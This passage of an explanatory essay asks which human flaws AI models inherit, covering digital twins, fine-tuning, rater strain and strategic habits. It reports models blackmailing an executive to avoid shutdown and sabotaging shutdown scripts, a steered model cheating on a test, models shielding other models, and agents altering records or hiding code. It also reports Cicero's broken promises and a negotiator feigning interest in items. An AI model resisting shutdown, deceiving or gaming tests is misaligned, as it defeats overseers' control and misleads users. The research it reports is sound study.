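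The newer model may be one reason, and the questions probably matter too. The researchers removed survey questions that duplicated the interview, but the transcripts still contained the answers to about one in ten of the rest and a basis for inferring about four in ten. For example, someone who describes a religious childhood and a weekly church group has nearly answered several questions about religion.

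*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) also reports good results for twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey. The twins' answers to other questions from the survey had a correlation of 0.59 with those people's answers, three times Peng and colleagues' figure. By contrast, *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) found that people's social-media posts did not consistently help models complete a personality test as those people would. For people with very high or low scores, the models often stayed near the middle of the scale. Twins seem to work better when the material they are built from is relevant to the questions.

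Interviews did not help twins predict people's choices when money was at stake. Park and colleagues had participants play five economic games, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale of 0 to 1, predictions from twins given only demographics were off by an average of 0.27, compared with 0.29 for twins given interviews and surveys. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have given an error of 0.28. When participants played the games again, their choices differed from their first ones by an average of 0.21.

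The researchers also measured eight distortions across the whole sample. Interviews and surveys reduced seven of them by about half, including the narrow spread of answers, but the eighth, hyper-rationality, did not shrink at all. In these games, "rational" means earning as much money as possible, so a generous person counts as irrational. The result therefore shows that the twins did not pick up how people behave with real money, but it doesn't show that they avoided a mistake.

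A two-hour interview may be the wrong kind of evidence. People can describe their religion and politics fairly well, but few could say how much money they would give a stranger, or notice that they overvalue things they have already paid for.

### Does fine-tuning carry more of the flaws?

Fine-tuning lets a model learn from what people did rather than from how they describe themselves. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, which contains more than 10 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments. They computed the loss only on the participants' responses, so the model learned to predict choices rather than the wording of instructions. On people it had not trained on, the average loss fell from 0.58 to 0.44, which means the probability it typically gave to a person's actual choice rose from about 56% to 64%. Psychological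 models that were each designed for one type of experiment averaged about 57%.

Centaur also reproduced some poor strategies when it made a series of choices on its own. In one game, players choose between spaceships, each of which usually flies to a particular planet, where they may find treasure. A careful player considers where each ship usually goes. A simpler strategy is to choose the same ship again after finding treasure, even if the ship reached that planet by a rare detour. People use either strategy or a mixture of both, and simulated runs of Centaur showed a similar range. This is better evidence of inherited flaws than a prompted twin's answer to a famous puzzle, because Centaur had to produce the pattern over many choices.

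Other human limits did not carry over. O'Grady (2025) reported in *Science* that critics had found Centaur could recall far more digits than people can and respond with superhuman reaction times. One of these critics, Jeffrey Bowers, ran his own tests with colleagues, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. People forget digits because their memory is limited, but a language model can look back at every digit in its prompt, even after training on people's choices.

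Several critics object to calling Centaur a model of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it models behaviour without proposing a mechanism of thought. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) acknowledges that Centaur matches the human mix of strategies in the spaceship game, but argues that only the outputs are alike and that Centaur lacks the constraints that shape human learning. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, see a fundamental limitation in how it understands instructions. The match in behaviour still stands, and it is enough for a flaw to cause trouble, but these objections make it harder to predict which flaws will appear in a situation unlike the training experiments.

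Centaur learned from thousands of people, and Psych-101 does not link one person's choices across experiments, so Centaur is not a twin of any particular person. Peng and colleagues' twins performed worse when built on Centaur instead of GPT-4.1.

Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Centaur*, had 601 people each complete several kinds of task and trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from the same person's choices in another. On tasks involving risk and delay, the model's loss on new people (lower is better) was 0.89 with no record of the person, 0.86 with somebody else's record and 0.79 with the right person's, so some personal habits carry over from one task to another. But on tasks such as sorting objects into categories, the right person's record was barely better than a stranger's (0.780 against 0.786). In a simple gambling task, the model's predictions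 of how often each person would choose badly also varied less than the actual rates did.

Ahn and colleagues compared prompted twins with fine-tuned twins of the same people, which Peng and colleagues made by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on participants' survey answers. After fine-tuning, the spread of the twins' answers to a typical question grew from 63% of the human spread to 93%. But the share of the variation between people that the twins captured through particular responses fell from 4.3% to 1.7%. In a second comparison, using Toubia and colleagues' data, that share fell from 5.7% to 0.5%.

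The vaccine question shows how both can happen. If 45% of twins refuse, the same share as among the real people, but the refusals are spread at random, the group totals match while each twin has only about a 50% chance of agreeing with the person it imitates (0.45² + 0.55² = 50.5%). If every twin accepts, 55% of them agree with the people they imitate. Fine-tuning of this kind can therefore reproduce the group's variety of flaws without giving each twin the flaws of the person it imitates.

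Fine-tuning can also improve predictions of individuals when the training data include the questions being tested. Park and colleagues fine-tuned an open model on other participants' interviews and their answers to the survey questions in the test. Its accuracy on new people rose from 69.0% to 75.2%. The training did not reduce hyper-rationality in the economic games. The model predicted contributions that were too high instead of too low, and it predicted the same choice for nearly everyone.

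### What post-training takes away

Prompted twins usually run on a chat model that developers have already trained to be helpful and correct. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) compared pretrained models with versions that developers had trained further to follow instructions, reason or process images. They tested the models on Psych-201, a dataset they assembled with nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 people. The versions with further training were almost always worse at predicting what people did.

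The average differences were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction training and 0.14 for reasoning training, but they have grown over time. In Alibaba's Qwen family, the gap for instruction training rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Reasoning tasks were among the most affected, which makes sense if developers reward correct answers on problems that people often get wrong.

Binz and colleagues also added facts about each participant to the prompt, including age, education, diagnoses and questionnaire answers, but this barely changed how well the model predicted that person's choices. Centaur did improve on its starting model, by 0.28 standard deviations, on experiments it had not trained on. Further training can therefore make a model more like people or less like them, depending on what the developer rewards.

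*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared how well pretrained models and versions later trained for approval predict people's choices. In games with several rounds, such as bargaining, the pretrained version predicted people better in 213 comparisons and the later version in 22. But the later versions usually did better on one-round games and on choices between lotteries. The researchers suggest that training for approval moves a model towards what people ought to do, which helps when people behave roughly that way and hurts when they respond to an opponent's earlier moves. A chat model can therefore be a reasonable guide to some human choices, but it is a doubtful starting point for copying someone's mistakes.

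### Why the chess clones learned more

The models of individual chess players described earlier clearly learned something about their own players' blunders. Their results contrast with those of digital twins partly because of how researchers scored them. A player's model predicted a single move only slightly better than the general model did, and researchers needed thousands of moves to identify a player reliably. Twins also contain some personal information, since the small correlation between their predictions and individual answers almost disappeared when Ahn and colleagues randomly reassigned the predictions to other people. With thousands of answers per person, researchers might be able to use twins to identify people too.

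But the difference on mistakes is probably real, and the training data are a likely reason. A chess clone learns from moves and predicts more moves, whereas a twin learns from answers about personality or politics and must predict a choice about vaccines or prices. The twins also had less data. Each twin in these studies had about 500 answers on dozens of subjects, while even 1,000 games, or some 30,000 moves, were too few for the original chess method.

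The starting models differ too. Each chess clone began as a model of ordinary players, including their blunders. Most twins begin with an assistant that developers have trained to give correct answers, so the prompt has to counteract that training.

If this explanation is right, twins would inherit more flaws from records of many similar decisions. An executive's AI double built from interviews and essays is like the twins in these studies. A double fine-tuned on thousands of the executive's past decisions on budget requests would be more like a chess clone, and more likely to reject the same good proposals the executive would.

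## Do people's fears pass into the models they train?

An executive may reject good proposals because one of his projects once failed badly and he dreads another failure. There is very little direct evidence on whether a particular person's fears carry over to a model. No published experiment seems to have trained one model on data from anxious people and another on data from calm ones, as researchers have done with men and women.

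Three claims are easy to confuse. The first is that a model acts as a frightened person would, for instance by braking early or trying to avoid being switched off. The second is that a model's judgements reflect the fear or distress of the people who rated its answers. The third is that the model itself feels afraid. Behavioural experiments can test the first two but not the third.

### A car trained on a driver's pulse

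Engineers have sometimes copied a stress response on purpose. In *Visceral Machines*, McDuff and Kapoor (2018) had four licensed drivers steer a simulated car through a maze for about 20 minutes each, with a pulse sensor on one finger. When people are startled or anxious, the body diverts blood from the fingers to the muscles and vital organs, so each pulse wave gets smaller. In one recording, the waves began to shrink before the driver hit a wall.

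The researchers trained a network to predict the size of the pulse wave from the driver's view, on a scale from 0 (most stressed) to 1 (calmest). They then trained a car by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns from the rewards they bring. The reward was

*r̂* = λ × *r* + (1 − λ) × *r̃*

where *r* is the reward for the task, such as speed, *r̃* is the predicted pulse, and λ sets the balance between them. Suppose that driving fast beside a wall earns 1 for speed and 0.2 for calm, while slowing down earns 0.4 and 0.8. At λ = 0.9, driving fast scores higher, by 0.92 to 0.44. At λ = 0.25, slowing down does, by 0.70 to 0.40.

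Values of λ around 0.25 worked best, and the car learned faster than from the task reward alone. With too much weight on stress, it stayed safe by barely moving. McDuff and Kapoor also tried counting only stress at first, then reducing its weight with every run. A car trained this way learned to avoid crashes sooner than one with a fixed balance. A simpler reward for keeping away from walls worked less well than the predicted pulse, so the network had probably learned about more than distance.

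The car became more cautious in scenes that would make a driver tense, but the experiment provides little evidence about whether it inherited one driver's fears. The main results used a single driver's pulse, and McDuff and Kapoor report similar results with the other drivers' data. They also rescaled the pulse measurements to run from 0 to 1, which would hide most differences in how strongly people reacted. Differences in what frightened them could have remained. If one driver tensed up at every harmless ramp, a car trained on his pulse might avoid ramps, but the researchers did not test for this.

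More recently, Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, recorded the brain activity of 20 people in a virtual-reality driving simulator while the car ahead braked without warning. They measured an electrical response that peaks 300 to 500 milliseconds after a surprising event. They then trained a network to predict from the images whether a scene would trigger a strong response, and it was right 82% of the time. When training a car to drive, they subtracted this prediction from the reward.

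| Method of training | Driving score in emergency braking (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 16 |
| With behavioural cloning | 55 |
| With a reward model based on three people's ratings of clips | 66 |
| With predicted brain responses | 79 |

Scores varied so much across each method's five training runs that the lead over human ratings could be chance. The improvement over reinforcement learning alone is much clearer. However, this brain response reflects surprise and mental effort more than fear. The network also learned from all the drivers together, so it would tend to lose any one person's peculiar reactions.

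Two other driving systems use a "fear" signal that engineers designed to estimate danger, rather than one that comes from a person. *Brain-SAD* (Rong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that predicts how nearby cars will move, calculates a fear level from the risk, and uses it to choose between normal driving and an emergency response. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a fear signal as a penalty during training.

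### Raters under strain

Distress could also enter a model through ratings. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that sustained strain may change which answers a rater prefers. They write *s* for the rater's state at the time, such as calm or distressed, and *pₛ* for the probability that a rater in that state prefers answer A to answer B. The reward model then learns from the average

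*p̄*(A over B) = average of *pₛ*(A over B) over all the states in which people rated

If a fraction *f* of the ratings come from people under strain, and strain changes their probability of choosing A by δ, the average becomes

*p̄* = *p*₀ + *f* × δ

where *p*₀ is the preference without strain. Suppose calm raters choose equally often between a comforting answer and a more practical one, while strained raters choose the comforting one 65% of the time. If a fifth of the ratings come from strained raters, the overall preference for comfort is 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.53.

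As with other shared flaws, collecting more ratings under the same conditions would not bring the 53% closer to 50%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, 53% corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.12. In the idealised RLHF calculation used earlier, with β = 0.1, that gap would move a model from giving the two answers equally often to giving the comforting one 77% of the time.

Shared working conditions cause a separate problem, because people who work side by side tend to give similar ratings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. The correlation doesn't change the average shift but makes it harder to measure. The value of 0.1 is illustrative, since nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF raters.

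All of this is a hypothesis that has not yet been demonstrated, though five tests have been proposed. The most direct would check whether raters come to prefer unconditional reassurance as they spend more time on disturbing material, but only companies have the records it requires. Outsiders could check whether a model is unusually soothing when users write about grief or loneliness but not when they ask factual questions. A positive result would still be ambiguous, because the developer may have wanted the model to respond that way. The pilot study that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan would only test whether their measures of soothing language work.

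The evidence on working conditions comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite reports of repeated exposure to violent and abusive material, heavy daily workloads, insecure contracts, little mental-health support and pressure to keep working while distressed. In 2023, Time magazine reported that workers in Kenya had labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI, through a contractor, for about $2 an hour or less. Those labels were for a system that detects harmful text. There is much less public evidence about people who rank a chatbot's answers, though some of them may also do safety labelling, and some of the conversations they rate concern abuse or self-harm.

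If the hypothesis is right, frightened raters may produce a model that reassures people too readily rather than one that seems frightened. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect strained raters to reward immediate comfort and validation. Someone looking for anxious language in the model's answers would miss this effect.

### Anxious answers

Distressing text can also make a model sound anxious without further training. Ben-Zion and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4 scored higher on a standard anxiety questionnaire after reading traumatic stories, and that relaxation exercises brought its score partway back down. The questionnaire was designed for people, who can report how they feel, but a model's score may show only that it continues distressing text in a similar tone. The researchers changed the prompt and not the training, so the experiment didn't test whose fears the model might have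 learned.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions and recorded its internal activity on each story. To find the pattern associated with an emotion, they took the average activity for that emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. They then compared otherwise identical messages in which a user reported feeling great after taking Tylenol. The pattern for "terrified" was stronger when the dose was 8,000 milligrams than when it was 1,000.

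These emotion patterns also affect what the model does. When the researchers strengthened the desperation pattern, the model began to cheat on a test, as Stanford's Luo Lab notes in a commentary. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the patterns also influence how often the model resorts to blackmail. They stress that none of this implies the model feels anything.

Their explanation is that representing emotions helps a model learn to predict human writing, since a frightened character will act differently from a calm one. This is good evidence that a model can act somewhat as a desperate person would. But the model learned the pattern from a vast number of writers, and would presumably have learned much the same one if any one of them had been fearless.

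### Why some models resist being switched off

The blackmail experiments put models in a situation where a person might well be afraid. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave models from several companies access to a fictional firm's email. Each model could discover that an executive planned to shut it down later that day and was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to expose him unless he cancelled the shutdown.

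One explanation for self-preservation in AI models is that they learn it from human writing, which is full of people who struggle to stay alive and fictional machines that refuse to be switched off. Yoshua Bengio, among others, has warned that imitating people can give models such drives. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, gives a different explanation, based on a 2008 argument by Steve Omohundro. A system that has been switched off can't finish its task, so a capable system with almost any goal has a reason to stay on. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding may strengthen this tendency if it rewards correct answers even when the model works around an obstacle or ignores an instruction to get them.

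If a model resists shutdown only to finish a task, the resistance should disappear when the task is over or when the instructions clearly put shutdown first. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. Some models sabotaged the shutdown script. According to Chin, stating more clearly that shutdown took priority reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it in most models.

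In a similar test with more explicit wording, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two OpenAI models complied with shutdown every time, even when the instructions said they would be wiped and replaced. They also complied every time when the shutdown came after they had submitted their answers. These results suggest that the models had resisted shutdown earlier because they were trying to finish the problems or were unsure which instruction took priority. If they had been imitating a strong fear of death, they should have kept resisting after the wording changed.

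The blackmail experiment is harder to explain this way. Most of the models still used blackmail when the researchers gave them no goal and told them their replacement would have the same aims. Some models questioned that assurance, so they may still have been trying to protect the company's interests. Others wrote that self-preservation was critical, as one would expect if they were imitating people.

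Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated where the behaviour came from in Anthropic's own models. They think it more likely that safety training left a gap, which the model filled with what it had learned in pretraining, than that later training encouraged the behaviour, either directly or as a side effect of teaching other skills. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This makes sense if safety training had shaped the Claude character but left the model's general expectations about AIs unchanged.

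The researchers then trained a model on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, along with stories about well-behaved AIs. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, and even models without the extra documents behaved better as it went on.

This supports the imitation explanation, but not conclusively, because good examples could counteract a behaviour that came from somewhere else. The reinforcement learning also used tasks meant to teach harmlessness, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when developers reward a model for solving mathematics or coding problems. A better test would be to train several copies of the same pretrained model on increasing amounts of such problems, with no safety training in between.

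Kutasov and colleagues suggest that models learned what to expect of AIs largely from science fiction. If they are right, the models were mostly not copying people's fear of death. But some science fiction presumably expresses a fear of machines, so the models may still have inherited a human fear by acting like the machines people were afraid of.

Models sometimes also protect other models from being shut down. University of California researchers suggest this may reflect a pattern in human data, since people protect those they care about (reported in Fortune, 2026). This behaviour is harder to explain as a model trying to finish its own task, unless the other model is helping with that task.

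The original blackmail test may no longer settle the question for newer models. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero on their tests of this kind. In a follow-up, Anthropic describes other failures in simulated workplaces, including altered records and a hidden code change. Chin sees the same motive behind such failures, but an agent can hide a code change for reasons unrelated to avoiding shutdown.

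A model may learn to resist shutdown without any frightened people or rebellious machines in its training data. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, searched for sets of about 150 ordinary-looking examples that would give a small model an unexpected behaviour after fine-tuning. They found thousands of such sets for eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown. Machine-learning researchers who read a sample of the sets and tried to identify a behaviour that each one caused were right only 63% of the time, when guessing would have been right half the time. The results show that a model can start acting as if it feared being switched off after training on examples in which a reader would notice no fear. They don't show how often this happens by accident, because Ye and colleagues deliberately looked for these datasets.

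## Do models pick up bluffing, shortcuts and other strategic habits?

A model that bluffs may not have learned to bluff from people. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) describes Pluribus, a poker program from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University that bluffed human opponents into folding. Pluribus learned by playing against itself. Bluffing wins money at poker, so training that rewards winning can produce bluffing even if no one demonstrates it.

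To find out whether a model has inherited a strategic habit, we have to separate what it learned by imitation from what it learned by pursuing a reward. We can do this for a few systems whose developers used both methods and described each stage.

### A negotiator trained on honest people

For *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) collected 5,808 negotiations between pairs of crowdworkers who had to divide up books, hats and balls. Each person saw only their own values for the items, and a pair that failed to agree got no points.

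The researchers, most of them at Facebook, first trained a model to imitate these conversations. They then improved it in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the model practised against a fixed copy of the imitation model and learned from the points it won. In planning, it generated ten possible messages, simulated how the conversation might continue after each, and sent the one with the highest expected score.

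The improved negotiator sometimes asked for items that were worthless to it, then gave them up as if making a concession. In one conversation, only the two hats had value to the model. It first asked for everything except the ball, then offered to settle for the hats. The person agreed, and the model scored ten out of ten.

Lewis and colleagues attribute the feigned interest to the pursuit of points. The people in their data were "generally honest", so the imitation model was unlikely to produce a deceptive message. Imitation still mattered, because planning could only choose among messages that the model already had some chance of generating. They mention numerous cases of feigned interest but don't report how often the crowdworkers did the same, and some of them may have.

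The imitation model instead compromised too readily. When it reached a deal with a person, it averaged 6.2 points and the person averaged 7.6. The typical demonstrator can't have had this habit, because the demonstrators bargained with each other, and two typical people should do equally well on average.

The copying itself probably contributed. As Lewis and colleagues note, there are fewer ways to accept an offer than to make another one, so an acceptance can be the most likely message even when people usually make a counter-offer. Suppose people accept 40% of the time, always in the same words, and otherwise choose evenly among 12 counter-offers, giving each a probability of 5%. The researchers ran the model at a temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. If the model chose whole messages this way, it would accept 84% of the time. It actually chose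 word by word, so the real effect is harder to calculate.

The improved negotiator also tended to open with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counter-offer. Lewis and colleagues suggest that it learned this from the crowdworkers' conversations, where such phrases usually came at the end and the other person rarely went on negotiating. Opening with one therefore seemed a good way to get an offer accepted. If that explanation is right, phrases that the crowdworkers had used honestly became misleading once the model started to pursue points.

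### Cicero's promises

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe. They negotiate in private and then all move at once, and nothing binds them to their promises. Meta's program Cicero played 40 online games in 2022 and scored more than twice the human average. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), by its developers Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes Cicero as "largely honest and helpful", while Park, Goldstein and colleagues call it "an expert liar".

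Cicero had two main parts. A language model, trained on messages from about 40,000 human games, wrote Cicero's messages to other players. A planning program, which had learned partly by playing against itself, chose the moves. To connect the two, the developers labelled each human message with a set of moves and trained the language model to write the message when given those moves.

Some players in the human games lied, for instance by promising to support an ally and then attacking him. If the developers had labelled such a promise with the attack, the language model would have learned to make friendly promises when the plan was to attack. Instead, they trained another model on cases in which players seemed to be telling the truth, and used it to predict which moves each message implied. The false promise then received the label "support", so the language model learned to make it when the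 plan was to support the ally. The lies stayed in the data, but because of the new labels, the language model largely didn't learn to lie from them.

Cicero could still break a promise, because it revised its plan after every message and played the latest version. It chose the action *a* with the highest value of

*u*(*a*) + λ × log τ(*a*)

where *u*(*a*) is the expected score and τ(*a*) is the probability of that action according to a model of human play that takes the conversation into account. The developers set λ to 0.003. Suppose Cicero has promised not to attack, and the model of human play gives a 90% chance of keeping the promise and a 10% chance of attacking. The second term favours keeping it by only 0.003 × ln 9, or about 0.007. If winning the game counts as 1, Cicero will attack whenever doing so raises its expected score by one percentage point. Human habits therefore had little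 influence on Cicero's own moves when there was something to gain. They counted for more in its predictions of other players, where the developers used a larger λ.

Park and colleagues' most serious example comes from a game in which Cicero played France. Cicero agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, promised England that it would defend those waters, and then told Germany that England believed the promise. Park and colleagues call this premeditated because Cicero made the plan before it made the promise.

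Cicero's design suggests how this could happen without the model having learned to lie. Cicero discarded messages that it predicted would lower its score, which would include warnings to a victim about an attack. Bakhtin and colleagues note that people may rarely be honest about hostile plans, which would leave the language model few examples of players announcing an attack. If so, Cicero may have inherited some of its reticence from people. We can't tell from the transcript alone how much each cause contributed.

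A smaller lie by Cicero looks more like imitation. After a technical failure took it offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. The planning program dealt only with moves, so the excuse probably came from the language model. But the people who had written such things may well have been telling the truth, and a true statement about a person's own life becomes false when a program repeats it.

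Park and colleagues' examples don't show how often Cicero deceived people. For *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran 24 new games between Cicero and human players who knew a bot was taking part. They used software to extract the moves a player promised in each message, then compared them with the moves the player made.

| Sender and recipient | Share of messages with a broken promise |
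|---|---|
| Person to person | 1.5% |
| Person to Cicero | 1.2% |
| Cicero to person | 0.76% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% |

Cicero broke promises to people about half as often as people broke promises to each other. Yet the players suspected that 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of other people's.

Only about half of the broken promises the software reported were real, and it missed about three in ten. It also counted broken promises per message, so a player who promised less would look more honest. The comparison is still useful evidence that Cicero was no more deceptive than the people it learned from. It doesn't contradict Park and colleagues, because a few well-timed betrayals can decide a game.

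### Newer models trained on human games

Fine-tuning can transfer a negotiating style. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) sorted messages into eight tactics, including compliments, apologies, reassurance and reasoning about moves. Language models used these tactics in different proportions from people, and fine-tuning on selected human messages brought the models closer to the human proportions.

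The eight tactics are hardly flaws, since players who used any of them tended to gain more territory that year, although the correlations were weak (0.13 to 0.24). Lying is not one of the eight, so we can't tell from these results whether the fine-tuned models also became more or less honest.

In other work, the developers wanted the model to learn deception. *Multi-agent KTO* (2025) describes a model that plays Werewolf, a party game in which a few players are secretly werewolves and the rest try to identify them. The first stage of training used records of real play, with notes on the reasoning behind each action and speech. This stage also used advice from experienced players, including how a werewolf can pose as the Seer, the villager who can check other players' identities. Unlike the book-and-hat negotiator, this model had human examples of deception and explanations of why it works.

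Models can also learn hard bargaining tactics from rewards. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) compared five leading models as they haggled over consumer goods. Opening with an aggressive offer and then making measured concessions worked better than a more accommodating approach. Training a model to get a good price would therefore favour these tactics, even if none of the people it imitated had used them.

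*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) found that models' usual strategies often differ from what people prefer. Prompting and fine-tuning the models with a dataset based on human preferences improved their bargaining. The paper's measures reward good bargaining, so the improvement doesn't show whether the models also picked up people's bad bargaining habits.

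### Clicking for no reason

DeepMind's AlphaStar, which beat two professional players of the strategy game StarCraft II in December 2018, shows what can happen to a habit that is merely useless. The program first learned by imitating human games, then improved by playing against other versions of itself (DeepMind, 2019).

Human players issue many commands that achieve nothing. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) examines a match between AlphaStar and the professional MaNa. MaNa reached his top speed of more than 600 actions a minute early in the game, mostly by switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving either an order.

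Oriol Vinyals, who led the project, told players in an online discussion in January 2019 that the program's behaviour was often "spammy" because it had learned by imitation. For example, it tended to repeat commands to move its units. This is good evidence that the habit came from people, since Vinyals could compare the program's behaviour at different stages of training. The habit probably survived because repeating an order usually does no harm. The later training also included a penalty that kept the program trying human-like behaviour.

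AlphaStar seems to have stopped making needless clicks when they would have hurt its play. DeepMind limited how many actions it could take, so a wasted click during a battle might use up an action it needed. Korzekwa found 14 five-second bursts of combat in which AlphaStar averaged more than 400 actions a minute, with no redundant clicking. But he looked only at the fastest moments, so the pattern might not hold for slower battles.

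Vinyals said the limits on AlphaStar's speed came from statistics on human players. *Did AlphaStar just click faster* relays a popular conjecture by outsiders that DeepMind had to raise the limit because clicks copied from human players were using up AlphaStar's allowance.

### The tricks of people paid to write

People who write training data also have strategic habits, such as saving effort. To build the SNLI dataset, researchers showed crowdworkers a photo's caption and asked them to write three sentences: one that was definitely true given the caption, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. A model then had to read the caption and one of the sentences and decide which of the three kinds the sentence was.

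Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier that received only the worker's sentence. It was right 67.0% of the time, although it should have had little useful information without the caption. Always choosing the most common answer would have been right 34.3% of the time. On MultiNLI, a more varied dataset, the classifier was right 52% to 54% of the time, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common answer.

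The classifier succeeded because the workers used stock tricks. One caption described a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The table gives the new sentences, slightly shortened.

| Kind of sentence | What the worker wrote | Trick |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely true | At least three people are on a loading dock | Make the details vaguer |
| Might be true | A woman sells bamboo sticks to provide for her family | Add a motive |
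| Definitely false | A woman is not taking money for her sticks | Add "not" |

Other tricks included replacing "dog" with "animal" to make a true sentence and saying that someone was asleep to make a false one. Some of these may have come from the employer's instructions, which used two dogs running through a field as an example. The true sentence mentioned "animals outdoors", and the one that might be true had puppies running "to catch a stick". Hundreds of people who read the same example could easily have acquired the same habits.

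More advanced models also received the caption, but they seem to have relied on the tricks too. One of the best models of the time scored 86.5% overall. It scored 93.4% on the problems that the simple classifier had solved without the caption and 72.7% on the others. Some of that gap may exist because the others were harder for different reasons.

Gururangan and colleagues note that the tricks don't make any particular example wrong, so a supervisor who checked the sentences one by one could have approved them all. The models in these tests only recognised the workers' habits and didn't write anything themselves. But a model trained by behavioural cloning to write such sentences would learn to use the tricks, because the demonstrators used them.

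### Telling the writers apart

Some writing habits are common to many people and others are particular to one person. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three datasets of questions or sentences written by crowdworkers. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, on each dataset with and without the writer's ID number.

| Dataset | Writers | Examples | Accuracy without ID | Accuracy with ID |
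|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 84 | 5,457 | 52.2% | 56.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 132 | 11,096 | 53.6% | 55.3% |
| MultiNLI | 380 | 402,517 | 82.9% | 84.5% |

Giving the model the writer's identity helped on all three datasets, though the gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance. BERT could also learn to identify CommonsenseQA's five most prolific writers from their text alone. It scored between 0.76 and 0.91 out of 1 for them, but below 0.5 for the most prolific writers in MultiNLI.

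Geva and colleagues then tested the models on writers who had not contributed to the training data. On OpenBookQA, they used five groups of five new writers, and accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than on a random test set of the same size. Each group had written only about 45 to 130 questions, so the individual figures are rough, but accuracy fell for all five groups. The results for CommonsenseQA and MultiNLI were mixed.

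A drop like this could simply mean that the new writers set harder questions. To check, Geva and colleagues held out one prolific writer at a time, then moved between 10% and 30% of that writer's questions into the training data, removing other questions to keep the total the same. If the writer's questions were just hard, this should have made little difference. In the two smaller datasets, accuracy on the writer's remaining questions quickly rose by 10 to 20 points, so the model benefited from learning how that person wrote. In MultiNLI, accuracy hardly changed. The researchers think this may be because MultiNLI is much larger and depends less on a few prolific writers.

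InstructGPT's reward models, by contrast, lost only about three points when predicting the choices of raters they had not learned from. The tasks are too different to compare exactly, but people probably reveal more of themselves by writing a question than by choosing between two answers. So a developer who wants to avoid one person's quirks has more reason to worry about who writes the demonstrations than about who compares the answers.

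### When the demonstrator uses a chatbot

Writers can save even more effort by having a language model do the work. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise abstracts. They used keystroke records and software that detects machine-written text to estimate that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model.

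A model trained on such summaries would partly be imitating another model, including any tendency to flatter or sound confident that the other model had learned from its own raters. The shortcut also weakens the protection of hiring many people, because contractors who paste in answers from the same chatbot will tend to share its mistakes.

The estimate comes from one task, on one website, more than three years ago. Veselovsky and colleagues warn that it may not apply to tasks that suit language models less well. Specialists who write training answers today can use far better models, but developers may also check the answers more carefully, so the share who use them could be higher or lower.

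### Which habits transfer most readily?

The loss used in behavioural cloning suggests an answer. Suppose a certain cue appears in a fraction *f* of the recorded situations, and that a person then follows a habit with probability *h*. A model that hasn't noticed the connection gives the habitual action some other probability, *b*. If the model learns the habit, its average loss falls by

*f* × [*h* × log(*h*/*b*) + (1 − *h*) × log((1 − *h*)/(1 − *b*))]

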